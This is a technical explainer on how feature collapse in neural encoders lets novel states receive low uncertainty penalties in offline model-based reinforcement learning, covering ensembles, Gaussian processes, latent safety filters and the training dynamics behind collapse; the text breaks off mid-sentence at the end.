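# How feature collapse lets novel states receive low uncertainty penalties

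## Uncertainty penalties, encoders and novel states

An uncertainty penalty is an amount that a training procedure subtracts from an agent's reward wherever the agent's model of the world is unreliable. Such penalties are used mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns behaviour by maximizing a numerical reward, to keep the agent out of situations that its training data did not cover. Many of the penalties that need less computation depend on the situation only through its features, a vector of numbers that a neural network called an encoder produces from a camera image or a set of sensor readings. Feature collapse occurs when the encoder produces the same or nearly the same features for different inputs. If one input is familiar and the other is novel, the novel state receives the low penalty meant for the familiar one.

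### Training a policy inside a learned model

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a probability distribution over actions given the current state. Training adjusts that distribution to increase the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted.

In the classic reinforcement learning setting, the agent acts, observes what follows and improves. This can be expensive or dangerous on a walking robot or in a hospital, so a large body of work uses the offline setting instead, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states. The policy is used in the real environment only after training ends.

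One way to get more out of a fixed dataset is to train a world model on it. This is a network that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. The policy can then train on simulated trajectories, called rollouts. Starting from a recorded state, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, and this repeats for tens or hundreds of steps. When the inputs are images, the world model usually works in feature space. An encoder compresses each image into features (also called a "latent state"), and a second network predicts the next features from the current features and the action.

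A learned model is most accurate near its training data, and its errors grow when it takes its own predictions as input. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) trained world models of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, on roughly six million recorded transitions. One model, trained with 8-step rollouts, had an average error of 0.274 over 32 steps and 0.458 over 160, on a scale where always predicting the dataset's mean gives about 1.

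Optimization adds its own bias. If a hundred plans all have a true return of 10, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2, the estimates are right on average. But the plan with the highest estimate will typically show a return of about 15 and still deliver 10, because choosing the highest estimate selects the largest overestimate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary prediction, where an error is often just an error. Policy training searches for actions with a high predicted return, so a slightly wrong model can become dangerously wrong once something optimizes against it. This is usually called model exploitation, and *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) places it where data coverage is thin. An agent that could still act in the world would try the overrated action, fail, and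 record data that corrected the model, but an offline agent can't collect that data.

### The penalized reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed a remedy that later work has widely copied. They train the policy inside the model as before, but on a different reward:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ u(s,a)

Here s is the state and a is the action. The ordinary reward is r(s,a), which the model may have to predict. The uncertainty penalty u(s,a) scores how unreliable the model is at that state and action, and the weight λ sets how much extra reward the policy must expect to accept one more unit of unreliability. If one plan has a predicted reward of 10 and a penalty score of 1, and a bolder plan has 14 and 5, the bolder plan scores higher at λ = 0.5 (11.5 to 9.5) but lower at λ = 2 (4 to 8). Because the penalty is soft, a policy may pass through uncertain states if they lead to enough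 reward. MOReL, a method from the same year, instead ends the rollout once uncertainty passes a threshold.

Ideally u would equal the true error, the gap between what the model predicts and what would happen. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalized return is a lower bound on the real one if u never underestimates that error and λ has the right value. But nobody can compute the true error without access to the real dynamics, as *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, so every practical method uses a proxy. Yu and colleagues say that their proxy has no guarantee, and they leave λ to the user, who should raise it if u underestimates the error and lower it if u overestimates it.

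The proxy can still work well. In one of their tests, the dataset showed a simulated four-legged "ant" running straight ahead, and the new task rewarded running at a 30-degree angle. A closely related algorithm without the penalty reached an average return of 13.6. With the penalty, the return was 2,530.9, above the 2,311.9 of the best trajectory in the dataset. On a second task, in which a simulated cheetah had to jump, the gain was much smaller, from about 2,970 to about 4,020.

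The importance of λ is clearest in robot experiments. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained walking policies for ANYmal D purely from recorded data and varied λ. At 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in imagination but failed badly outside the model, colliding or not walking at all. At 2.0 or above, they became too cautious. Zymla and colleagues rebuilt this setup in simulation, because the published code covered only online training, and found the same pattern. Without a penalty, the imagined reward was higher and the policy visited more uncertain states, and the gap between imagined and simulated return shrank as λ grew. Both results depend on u rising where the model is wrong.

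### What the penalty measures, and from what

The uncertainty that matters here is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and more relevant data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, so even someone who knew the true probabilities could not predict the outcome with certainty (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026, *probly*). A fair coin toss is the usual example. A policy need not avoid a coin toss merely because it is random, but it should avoid a state about which the model had no data.

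Early penalties blurred the two. Yu and colleagues train several networks, each of which outputs a predicted next state together with an estimate of the noise around it, and they take the largest noise estimate as u. *Revisiting Design Choices* lists this score under the name "Max Aleatoric". The more common choice now is ensemble disagreement, the spread of predictions among separately trained models; *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) gives the standard deviation of ensemble predictions as its example of existing practice. In Bista's version, with M models f₁ to f_M and their average prediction μ,

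u(s,a) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖fₘ(s,a) − μ(s,a)‖²

Networks that start from different random weights tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to disagree elsewhere, but nothing guarantees that disagreement. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that if all members make the same mistake far from the data, the ensemble makes it too.

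Ensembles are a strong baseline. Hofman and colleagues compared methods on networks that had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then met images of quite different kinds. Deep ensembles separated the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones clearly better than a plain single network did. (When the task was only to flag likely mistakes on ordinary ImageNet pictures, the single network was highly competitive, so the weakness lies with novelty in particular.)

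The objection to ensembles is that M networks need M times the computation, memory and storage of one. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) gives five as the common size. Training even one large world model takes a lot of computation. Another text titled *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends to foundation models, calls training an ensemble of diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, "computationally daunting". Every forward pass also takes time, which is limited for a robot that must react in real time.

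There are two ways to avoid training several full networks. Li and colleagues attach five small prediction heads to one large feature extractor, so only the heads can disagree; Zymla and colleagues do the same. Other methods drop the ensemble and compute u from a single network. Several of these measure how far a new input's features lie from those of the training data, or how rare they are under a density fitted to the training features. Liu and colleagues place a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose predictions come with a variance, on top of the features. With a suitable similarity function, the variance grows as the input moves away from the training points.

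Another method uses a network with fixed random weights. A second network learns to imitate its output on the training data, and the imitation error serves as the penalty, since it should be small on familiar inputs and larger on others. Earlier researchers had judged that this penalty didn't separate familiar inputs from novel ones well enough for offline reinforcement learning. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov et al., 2023) traced the problem to the way the random network combined its inputs, which made the penalty too hard for the policy to minimize. With a different way of combining them, the method performed comparably to ensemble-based ones on a standard benchmark.

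What matters for feature collapse is the input that each score receives.

| Score | What u is | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in feature space | Distance from the features of the input to those of the training data | Encoder output |
| Density in feature space | Rarity of the features under a fitted distribution | Encoder output |
| Gaussian process on features | Predictive variance | Encoder output |
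| Ensemble of heads on a shared extractor | Spread among the heads | Output of the one shared encoder |
| Ensemble of whole networks | Spread among the networks | The input itself, through a separate encoder in each member |
| Error against a random network | Failure to imitate a fixed random network | Either the input or encoder output, as the designer chooses |

An ensemble of whole networks can also belong in the fourth row. If its members take a world model's features as input, they all depend on that model's encoder, even if they were initialized independently.

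Designers of single-network scores want distance awareness. Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty score rises steadily with the distance between a new input and the training data, under an appropriate metric. Much depends on the choice of metric. For sentences, they want one that measures difference in meaning rather than the number of changed words. Pixel distance is a similarly poor guide for a robot's camera, because a passing cloud changes nearly every pixel but matters little, while a block that has slipped by a centimetre changes few pixels but may matter a great deal.

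A Gaussian process is distance-aware with respect to its input. Liu and colleagues give it features rather than raw images, because with the usual similarity functions it generalizes poorly on high-dimensional data. It therefore measures distances between features, and the method is distance-aware in the original sense only if the encoder keeps distant inputs far apart in feature space. To help with this, the method also includes spectral normalization, which limits the encoder's weights.

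The same scores are also useful outside training. A high uncertainty score lets a person step in before a decision, while a confident wrong answer may go unquestioned, as Gillis and Trappenberg note. A wrongly low score therefore removes both the penalty and the warning that a person should step in.

### A tower that falls in a new way

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm play Jenga, which involves pulling blocks from a wooden tower without toppling it. The arm acts on images from two cameras. Its world model learned from 720 recorded attempts: 480 successes, 150 in which the arm never touched the tower and 90 failures. Such a dataset lacks most of the ways a tower can fall. Seo and colleagues trained a safety filter inside the world model. The filter is a policy that takes over when the next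 action looks likely to end in a collapse.

Seo and colleagues first show the danger with a simulated car that must stay out of a region its training data never entered. When the world model imagines the car driving in, the next imagined frame shows the car in a safe place elsewhere. They explain that the model predicts familiar features for unfamiliar situations. This affects which uncertainty score to use. In a related test with the same car, a filter that used only the density of the features detected 56% of the unsafe states. Filters detected 87% with the density of features and action together, and 95% with a form of ensemble disagreement that removes each member's own noise estimate.

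The ensemble score also helped on the real tower. When the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down, fewer ended in failure when the filter used the score than when it didn't. But the members of this ensemble receive only features and an action, not the camera image.

Now suppose the arm pushes a block near the base and the tower starts to twist in a way that none of the 720 recordings shows. The encoder has learned mostly from upright towers, so it might give the twisting tower the same features as an upright one.

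## What feature collapse is and what it is not

If the encoder gives the twisting tower the features of an upright one, any score computed only from those features will be the same for both towers. Let f be the encoder, and let U be whatever calculation turns features into a penalty, so that an input x receives u(x) = U(f(x)). Exact feature collapse means that f(x) = f(x′) for a novel input x and a familiar input x′. Then

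u(x) = U(f(x)) = U(f(x′)) = u(x′)

This holds for every U, so a better score on the same features can't help. If the penalty also depends on the action, the two states get the same penalty for the same action. The world model's predictor works from these features too, so it predicts the same future for both towers.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) applies the argument to safety filters. Suppose an action is safe in one state and dangerous in another, and the encoder gives both states the same features. A filter whose only inputs are the features and the action must then accept the action in both states or refuse it in both, so it is wrong in one of them.

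Exact equality is rare in a network with continuous outputs. Near collapse, where the feature distance ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ is tiny relative to the input distance d(x, x′), is more common. Multiplying every feature by 1,000 would change the feature distances and nothing else, so a natural way to judge whether one is tiny is to compare it with the typical feature distance between familiar inputs. A very steep U could still separate two nearly collapsed inputs, but it would also react to equally small, harmless differences among familiar ones.

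A collapsed input has the same features as a familiar input, so the two must have exactly the same density in feature space. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses this to rule out collapse. If the densities of the novel test inputs don't overlap with those of the familiar ones, none of the novel inputs has collapsed. Overlap doesn't prove collapse, however, because two points on opposite sides of a cluster can have equal density and quite different features.

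### The two-blob picture

The term feature collapse comes from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020). The paper's method classifies an image by the nearest of several class centres in feature space and uses the distance to that centre as the uncertainty. Training pulls familiar images towards the right centre but doesn't determine where unfamiliar images go. Feature collapse occurs when the features of unfamiliar images land among those of familiar ones.

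*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates feature collapse in two dimensions. The training data are two round blobs of points, one for each class. A grid of unrelated points covers the area around them, and a star marks one point far from both blobs. After training, an unconstrained network squeezes the whole plane onto a single line, and the star lies on top of one of the classes. A Gaussian process on these features would assign the star as little uncertainty as the class data. The paper also shows a network with residual connections (layers that add a learned change to their input) and spectral normalization. In that network's feature space, the points keep their relative distances and the star stays away from the training data.

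### When the lost difference matters

Every useful encoder discards some information, and often it should. Suppose someone paints a wall of the robot's workshop in a colour that appears in none of the recordings. An encoder that ignores wall colour gives the repainted room the same features as the old one. That fits the definition of feature collapse, but it does no harm because the model's predictions about the blocks remain correct. A high penalty would only keep the robot out of a room it can handle. Now suppose the encoder ignores a crack in a load-bearing beam. The cracked beam gets the same features as a sound one, so the model predicts that it will hold, and the penalty is just as low.

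The training data may not show whether a model is right to drop a feature. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with two measurements, x₁ and x₂, both usually within a few units of zero, and a label that depends only on the sign of x₁. The best classifier drops x₂ altogether. Suppose it then receives the input (1, 1000). Dropping x₂ was right if it is the temperature on a distant planet, but if it is a patient's test result, a value of 1,000 should be flagged. The dataset is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge about the world.

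For this reason, some definitions build meaning into the input distance d. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) uses a distance that is above zero only for inputs that differ in meaning. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) considers a camera system that estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway. A change in sideways offset or heading must change the features, while the time of day is a matter of style. With such a distance, the repainted wall no longer counts as collapse, but the cracked beam still does.

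Nobody has a general formula for this distance. Valentin concedes that it is hard to define, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about high-dimensional data. It also notes that spectral normalization corresponds to Euclidean distance, which for images is a distance between pixel values.

A model can also be badly wrong without feature collapse. Suppose a walking robot stands when its foot lands one centimetre inside the edge of a step, but falls when it lands one centimetre beyond the edge. The inputs differ slightly and their features differ in proportion, so the encoder has preserved the distance. A model that has seen only the first case may still predict that the second foothold is equally good, and a distance-based penalty will stay low because the new state is close to the data. The error comes from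 assuming that nearby states have similar outcomes, so an encoder that preserves distances perfectly would not change the result.

*Latent Safety Filters* (2026) puts a number on the harm. It takes all the states that share one feature vector z, a set known as a fiber, and chooses one of them, x_z, as a reference. If h(x) measures how safe a state is, the "fiber defect" is

D(z) = sup [h(x_z) − h(x)]

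where the supremum (in effect, the maximum) runs over all states in the fiber that the system can reach. Let h be the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the reference state has 2 metres of clearance and the worst state with the same features has 0.3, the defect is 1.7 metres, and a filter has to subtract that margin from any guarantee it gives for the reference. If the states in the fiber differ only in wall colour, the defect is zero. The harm of a collapse thus depends on whether the discarded difference changes what happens next.

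### Neural collapse and constant features

Neural collapse is one of two other phenomena with names similar to feature collapse. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documents that, late in a classifier's training, the features of all the training examples in a class become nearly identical. Jimenez and Katzfuss describe this as closely related to feature collapse but distinct from it, and they use measures of neural collapse to find an earlier layer with more informative features. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs of cats but not of mice. If the cat photographs have nearly identical features and a mouse photograph has very different ones, neural collapse has occurred without feature collapse. Feature collapse has occurred without neural collapse if the features of the cat photographs are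 spread out and those of the mouse photograph fall in the middle of them.

The other phenomenon comes from self-supervised learning, which trains an encoder without human labels, for example by making the features of two altered copies of an image agree. The easiest way to make them agree is to give every image the same features. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) calls this complete collapse and distinguishes it from dimensional collapse, in which the features vary but fill only part of the available space. The paper demonstrates dimensional collapse with SimCLR, a training method that pushes the features of different images apart. After 100 passes through ImageNet, the encoder's 128-dimensional features did not vary in a number of directions.

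World models that predict features are open to the same shortcut, because if every observation has the same features, the next features are trivial to predict and the error is zero. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) explains that every such model therefore includes some guard. One kind penalizes features that vary too little, and another pushes their overall distribution towards a Gaussian (normal) distribution. An encoder with constant features would have feature collapse for every pair of inputs. But a guard against constant features works on the training data as a whole, so a novel state's features can still fall among those of the training data, even when the training features are perfectly spread.

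### Well-spread features that lose novelty

Fang, Yao and Cheng (2026), in *ATLAS*, use three points to show why a good spread is not enough. Suppose one encoder places three states at −1, 0 and 1, and another places the same states at −1, 1 and 0. Any test of the overall distribution gives both encoders the same result because they use the same three values. But the first two states are 1 apart under the first encoder and 2 apart under the second. A penalty based on distance depends on which states are neighbours, and the distribution does not determine this.

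They then measured the problem in LeWM, a recent world model with a Gaussian guard. A planner used the model to choose actions in 200 episodes of PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. At every step, the researchers recorded how far the current state was from its 50 nearest neighbours in a bank of 1,500 training frames, at several depths of the encoder. They used AUROC to measure how well this distance predicted that the episode would fail. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode has a larger distance than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance.

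| Task | Encoder's patch features | Features used for planning | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OGBench-Cube (robot arm) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

The patch features are averages over the small image patches into which the encoder divides each frame. They come from the encoder's last layer, just before the step that produces the planning features, so the signal mostly disappears in that step. This need not be exact collapse, because the planning features may still differ between novel and familiar states in a way that plain distance doesn't detect. The planner also had no access to the score, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a policy tries to keep the score low.

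Fang and colleagues respond with ATLAS, a training method that adds a loss to make distances between planning features match those between patch features, and replaces LeWM's Gaussian guard with a stricter one. With ATLAS, the AUROC of the planning features on PushT rose from 0.44 to 0.75. Success on the more novel half of the TwoRoom episodes rose from 41.2% to 61.0%, although gains on the other two tasks were small. The new loss doesn't account for all of the improvement on TwoRoom, since success over all episodes was 58.0% with LeWM, 73.9% with the stricter guard alone, and 74.0% with the full method.

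*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) gives a simpler example. The scene contains two balls, only one of which the agent controls, and planning requires the positions of both. A LeWM model's features were well spread, but the distances between them were almost uncorrelated (−0.0008) with differences in the controlled ball's position. Their correlation with differences in the other ball's position was 0.40.

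### What the sensor never received

Sometimes the encoder can't distinguish two states because the sensors didn't record the difference between them. This is partial observability, whereas in feature collapse the encoder discards a difference that was in its input. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) simulates a vehicle that has to leave a hot area before it overheats. An ordinary colour camera doesn't record heat, and a safety policy trained with colour images alone stays in the hot area. A policy trained with infrared images as well accelerates out in time. No change to the encoder would solve the problem with the colour camera alone.

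One can tell the two problems apart by checking whether another encoder recovers the difference from the same input. Mootz and colleagues did this in a task where a planner steers a ball through a maze containing a movable block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The block was plainly visible in the images, but in the world model's features, the median distance between the two scenes of a pair was about 0.00001 of the distance between scenes from different pairs. The filter on those features treated both scenes the same in every pair, rejecting the push in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. A second encoder, trained only on labels of safe and dangerous actions, received the same images. Its filter was right about both scenes in 86% of the pairs, so the images contained the information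 that the first encoder had dropped.

This experiment shows that a world model's encoder can merge states with opposite outcomes even when its training data contained both kinds. It doesn't strictly test novelty. The block stood in a random place in every training episode, so both scenes in each pair were of a familiar kind.

### Good features, bad score

A penalty can also fail when the features are fine. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, separate the two failures with an "oracle", a simple linear classifier that they train on the features of both familiar and novel images. No real detector has this advantage, since the novel images aren't available in advance. Where even the oracle can't separate the two groups, they blame the features. Where the oracle succeeds and an ordinary distance score does not, the score is at fault,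 often because it gives equal attention to many directions that have nothing to do with the novelty. On networks trained on ImageNet, limiting the distance to the most relevant directions improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. (The oracle is linear, so its failure doesn't quite prove that the information is gone.)

In one of their demonstrations, the features themselves are poor. A network was trained to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and a standard distance score had an AUROC of 0.537.

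The clearest example of a failing score is a Gaussian process with random features. An exact Gaussian process becomes too expensive on large datasets, so some methods approximate it with a weighted sum of a fixed number of randomly chosen waves. Liu and colleagues' method, described above, does this. (The waves are "features" in a different sense from the encoder's.) If φ(x) is the vector of wave values at x, the variance is

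v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ [I + (1/σ²) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ]⁻¹ φ(x)

where the sum runs over the training points xᵢ, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the noise variance. Each training point adds a term to the matrix in brackets. The number of waves is fixed, so a large enough dataset determines all their weights precisely, and the same weights produce the prediction in regions without any data. From then on the variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/n everywhere, where n is the number of training points.

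In their 2021 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated this on a one-dimensional problem with no training data between −3 and 3. With 1,000 training points, the random-feature model had a wide uncertainty band across the gap. With 1 million points from the same distribution, the band was as narrow in the gap as where there were data. A different approximation, which summarizes the data with a small set of learned reference points and leaves the Gaussian process's similarity function unchanged, was about equally uncertain in the gap at both sizes. All other settings were the same, so replacing the score was enough to fix the problem, whereas it would not have helped at all with feature collapse.

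This failure has been known for longer than feature collapse. *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces* (2017) named it "variance starvation". With 1,000 waves, the uncertainty was reasonable at 100 observations, worse at 1,000 and very small at 5,000, and the paper says serious trouble begins when there are about as many observations as waves. *Gaussian Processes and Statistical Decision-making in Non-Euclidean Spaces* (2022) objects to the name, because the same lack of capacity can also make the error bars far too wide. For an uncertainty penalty, the danger is error bars that are too narrow. On a dataset as large as Zymla and colleagues', a score built from 1,000 waves could give a low penalty even in regions the robot never visited.

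## Why training maps unfamiliar inputs onto familiar features

A training loss depends only on the training data, so the features of a novel state are a by-product of fitting the weights to familiar states. Researchers have offered several explanations for why those features can end up among the features of familiar states. Proofs support a few of them, mostly for idealized versions of training. The others rest on measurements or on plausible arguments that nobody has tested in isolation.

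### Information that does not help predict the label

A linear version of the earlier example with two measurements shows how training comes to drop one of them. The label is y = x₁, and the encoder produces a single feature, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which also serves as the prediction. If the coordinates vary independently around zero, the average squared error is

(w₁ − 1)² Var(x₁) + w₂² Var(x₂)

Training lowers this error by moving w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0. After that, changing x₂ has no effect on the feature.

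Suppose x₂ is 0 in all the training data, for example because it marks a fault that never occurred during recording. The second term is then always 0, so the loss doesn't depend on w₂. Gradient descent alone would leave w₂ at its random starting value, say 0.5. The novel input (1, 10) would then have a feature of 6, against 1 for the familiar input (1, 0). But many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it removes a thousandth of w₂ per step, w₂ is about 0.003 after 5,000 steps, and the novel input's feature is 1.03.

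A wider encoder could avoid this by outputting x₂ as a second feature that the final layer ignores. The predictions and the loss would stay the same. A loss on labels therefore permits feature collapse but doesn't require it, and whether collapse happens depends on what else affects the weights.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a stronger result for an idealized learner. They consider narrow datasets, such as one that contains only microscope slides, and separate the "domain" information (this is a slide) from the information that distinguishes the classes. The learner minimizes

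I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where z is the feature vector, β is a weight, and I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term makes any information about the input costly, and the second offsets the cost for information about the label. Domain information is the same for every class, so it adds cost without any benefit, and the best z contains none. Ordinary training has no explicit term of the first kind, however. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice, and they did not measure the mutual information itself.

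One study measured how well classifiers trained on narrow datasets could flag images from outside those datasets, such as handwritten digits. It scored each image by its nearest-neighbour distance in the classifier's features. A threshold that caught 95% of the outside images also wrongly flagged 25.8% of the familiar ones, on average over ten datasets. When the same distance was measured in the features of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a wide variety of images, only 0.9% were wrongly flagged. The classifiers' features had lost much of the information that separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but far from all of it.

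In a follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) examined networks with 2,048 features. On six of eight narrow datasets, the features of the training images varied in only about as many directions as there were classes. On a dataset of rocks, whose pictures differ a lot within each class, the number of directions was about 62 times the number of classes. For the six datasets, novel images usually had more of their features outside the main directions than familiar images did (in 28 of 30 test splits), which is a signal of novelty. But the amounts were small, and a plain distance adds up differences over all directions, so the large differences between classes outweigh them.

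Hermann and Lampinen (2020) ran a more controlled experiment in *What shapes feature representations?*, using generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained networks to classify one of the three features, then trained linear classifiers to recover the other two from the upper layers. The linear classifiers were less accurate than those trained on an untrained network's layers, but better than chance. So training suppresses irrelevant information without fully erasing it. But these classifiers, like the linear "oracle" described earlier, learned from labelled examples, which an uncertainty penalty does not have.

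Training can also suppress information that predicts the label if something easier predicts it too. When colour and shape both perfectly predicted the label, Hermann and Lampinen's networks represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to recover than it had been before training.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues added one pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, at a position that gave away the label. A standard network classified the training images perfectly, but it misclassified 73.8% of the test digits when the pixel was missing. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, falls as the features predict the label better, so once the pixel predicts the label perfectly, encoding the digit's shape as well can't lower the loss further. Similarly, if every recorded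 Jenga collapse began with the top block sliding, an encoder that tracked only the top block could predict them all while ignoring a twist lower in the tower.

The loss is at least part of the cause, because changing it helped. Jacobsen and colleagues used an invertible network, whose last layer determines the input exactly. Classification uses only some of the numbers in that layer, the class scores. Jacobsen and colleagues modified the loss to remove label information from the other numbers, so that the class scores had to carry it. This cut the error on images without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%.

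They also combined the class scores of one photograph with the unused last-layer outputs of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the first photograph's scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Only the class scores collapse here. The full last layer of an invertible network keeps all the information about the input, so a penalty computed from the whole layer could still differ between the two pictures.

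Postels and colleagues attribute feature collapse in general to this kind of shortcut, but they cite earlier work for the explanation and do not test it.

### The determinant argument in deep kernel learning

Deep kernel learning trains an encoder together with a Gaussian process on its features. A more specific argument applies here, because the training objective contains a term that falls when features move closer together. The objective is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model as a whole assigns to the training outputs y. Its logarithm is

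log p(y) = −½ log|K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y + constant

K is the table of similarities between the features of the N training points, σ² is the noise variance, and the vertical bars denote the determinant. The first term is usually called the complexity penalty and the second the data fit.

The model also learns an overall scale s. We can write K + σ²I = sA, where A holds the similarities, scaled so that each point has similarity 1 with itself, plus the noise variance divided by s. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = yᵀA⁻¹y / N. With this s, the data-fit term equals −N/2 for any encoder. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) proves this for regression. On the paper's toy problem with 200 points, the term settled near −100 in all five training runs.

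The remaining term is the complexity penalty, which falls as the determinant falls. For two points with similarity k and no noise, the determinant of A is 1 − k². Raising k from 0.1 to 0.99 lowers the determinant from 0.99 to 0.0199, and half its logarithm from −0.005 to −1.96. That change alone would make the training outputs about seven times as probable. Van Amersfoort and colleagues conclude that the objective directly encourages feature collapse.

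Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that this treats s as fixed. The best s depends on the similarities and on the outputs, so the data fit comes back through it. The full cost to minimize is (N/2) log s + ½ log|A|. For two points without noise, it works out as follows:

| Similarity k | Determinant | Cost if both outputs are 1 | Cost if the outputs are 1 and −1 |
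|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

Moving the points together lowers the loss if their outputs agree and raises it by the same amount if their outputs are opposite. Wilson and colleagues are therefore right that the determinant alone doesn't decide whether training moves the points together. They add that the original argument would apply equally to an ordinary Gaussian process, which could shrink the determinant by treating all its inputs as similar but in practice doesn't.

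An encoder can move each point separately, so it can bring together the points whose outputs agree and leave the others apart. In Ober and colleagues' toy problem, the learned similarity was close to 1 at every input they plotted, and runs with less similarity reached a lower marginal likelihood. Training on small random batches reduced the resulting overfitting on most of their datasets. On the toy problem, sampling many possible sets of encoder weights instead of choosing the best set restored wide uncertainty away from the data.

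The informal proof in van Amersfoort and colleagues' appendix is also narrower than their claim that the objective pushes far-away points onto the features of training points. It shows that the likelihood grows without limit if the encoder can map two data points ever closer together and the noise can approach zero. The noise condition matters because, with a relative noise of 0.1, for example, the determinant for two points can't fall below 0.21. The proof also holds s at its optimum while the determinant shrinks, a step that Wilson and colleagues dispute. Most importantly, K contains only training points, so the features of a novel state could be anywhere without changing the likelihood. If the training points moved together and the novel state stayed where it was, the novel state would become easier to detect.

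The encoder's shared weights must explain why novel inputs are also mapped onto familiar features. A network that flattens the training data onto a line will probably flatten the surrounding space too, as the unconstrained network did in the two-blob picture. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show a similar result on two-dimensional data forming two interlocking crescents, where an unconstrained deep kernel was confident far from both. The formula implies that training points with matching outputs are drawn together, but the claim that novel points move with them is a conjecture supported by toy examples.

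### Features learned from rewards and values

An agent's encoder often learns from rewards instead of labels. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a family of world models that learn to predict rewards or values (a state's value is the expected return from it) without reconstructing the full observation. The argument about labels also applies here, since a detail that never affected reward in the data doesn't help the prediction. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that such a detail may still matter for safety. For example, if a delivery robot's reward is its speed, a child standing near the path doesn't change the reward but would make an accident much more harmful.

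Merging states also affects the value estimate. *Breaking Habits* (2025) explains that a value computed from features is an average over all the states that share them. Suppose an encoder gives the same features to wet floors, whose true value is 2, and dry floors, whose true value is 10. If the data contain both equally often, the estimate is 6, and the prediction errors at least show that something is missing. If the data contain only dry floors, the estimate is 10 and fits every recorded state.

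Value learning can also make the features of different inputs more similar. Temporal-difference learning trains a network to estimate Q(s,a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. Its target is r + γQ(s′,a′), the reward plus the network's own discounted estimate for the next state and action. *DR3* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) tracked the features φ of consecutive state-action pairs while networks learned from recordings of two Atari games. The dot product φ(s,a)·φ(s′,a′), a rough measure of similarity, kept rising even after the average estimate had levelled off. It stayed low when the network learned directly from recorded returns, or when a′ was always the action in the recording. It rose only when the algorithm chose a′ itself, so that the pair (s′,a′) might not occur in the data.

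Their explanation is a theorem about noisy training. A large network can fit the data with many different weights, and the noise makes some of these solutions more stable than others. Under the simplest noise model, training favours solutions with a low value of

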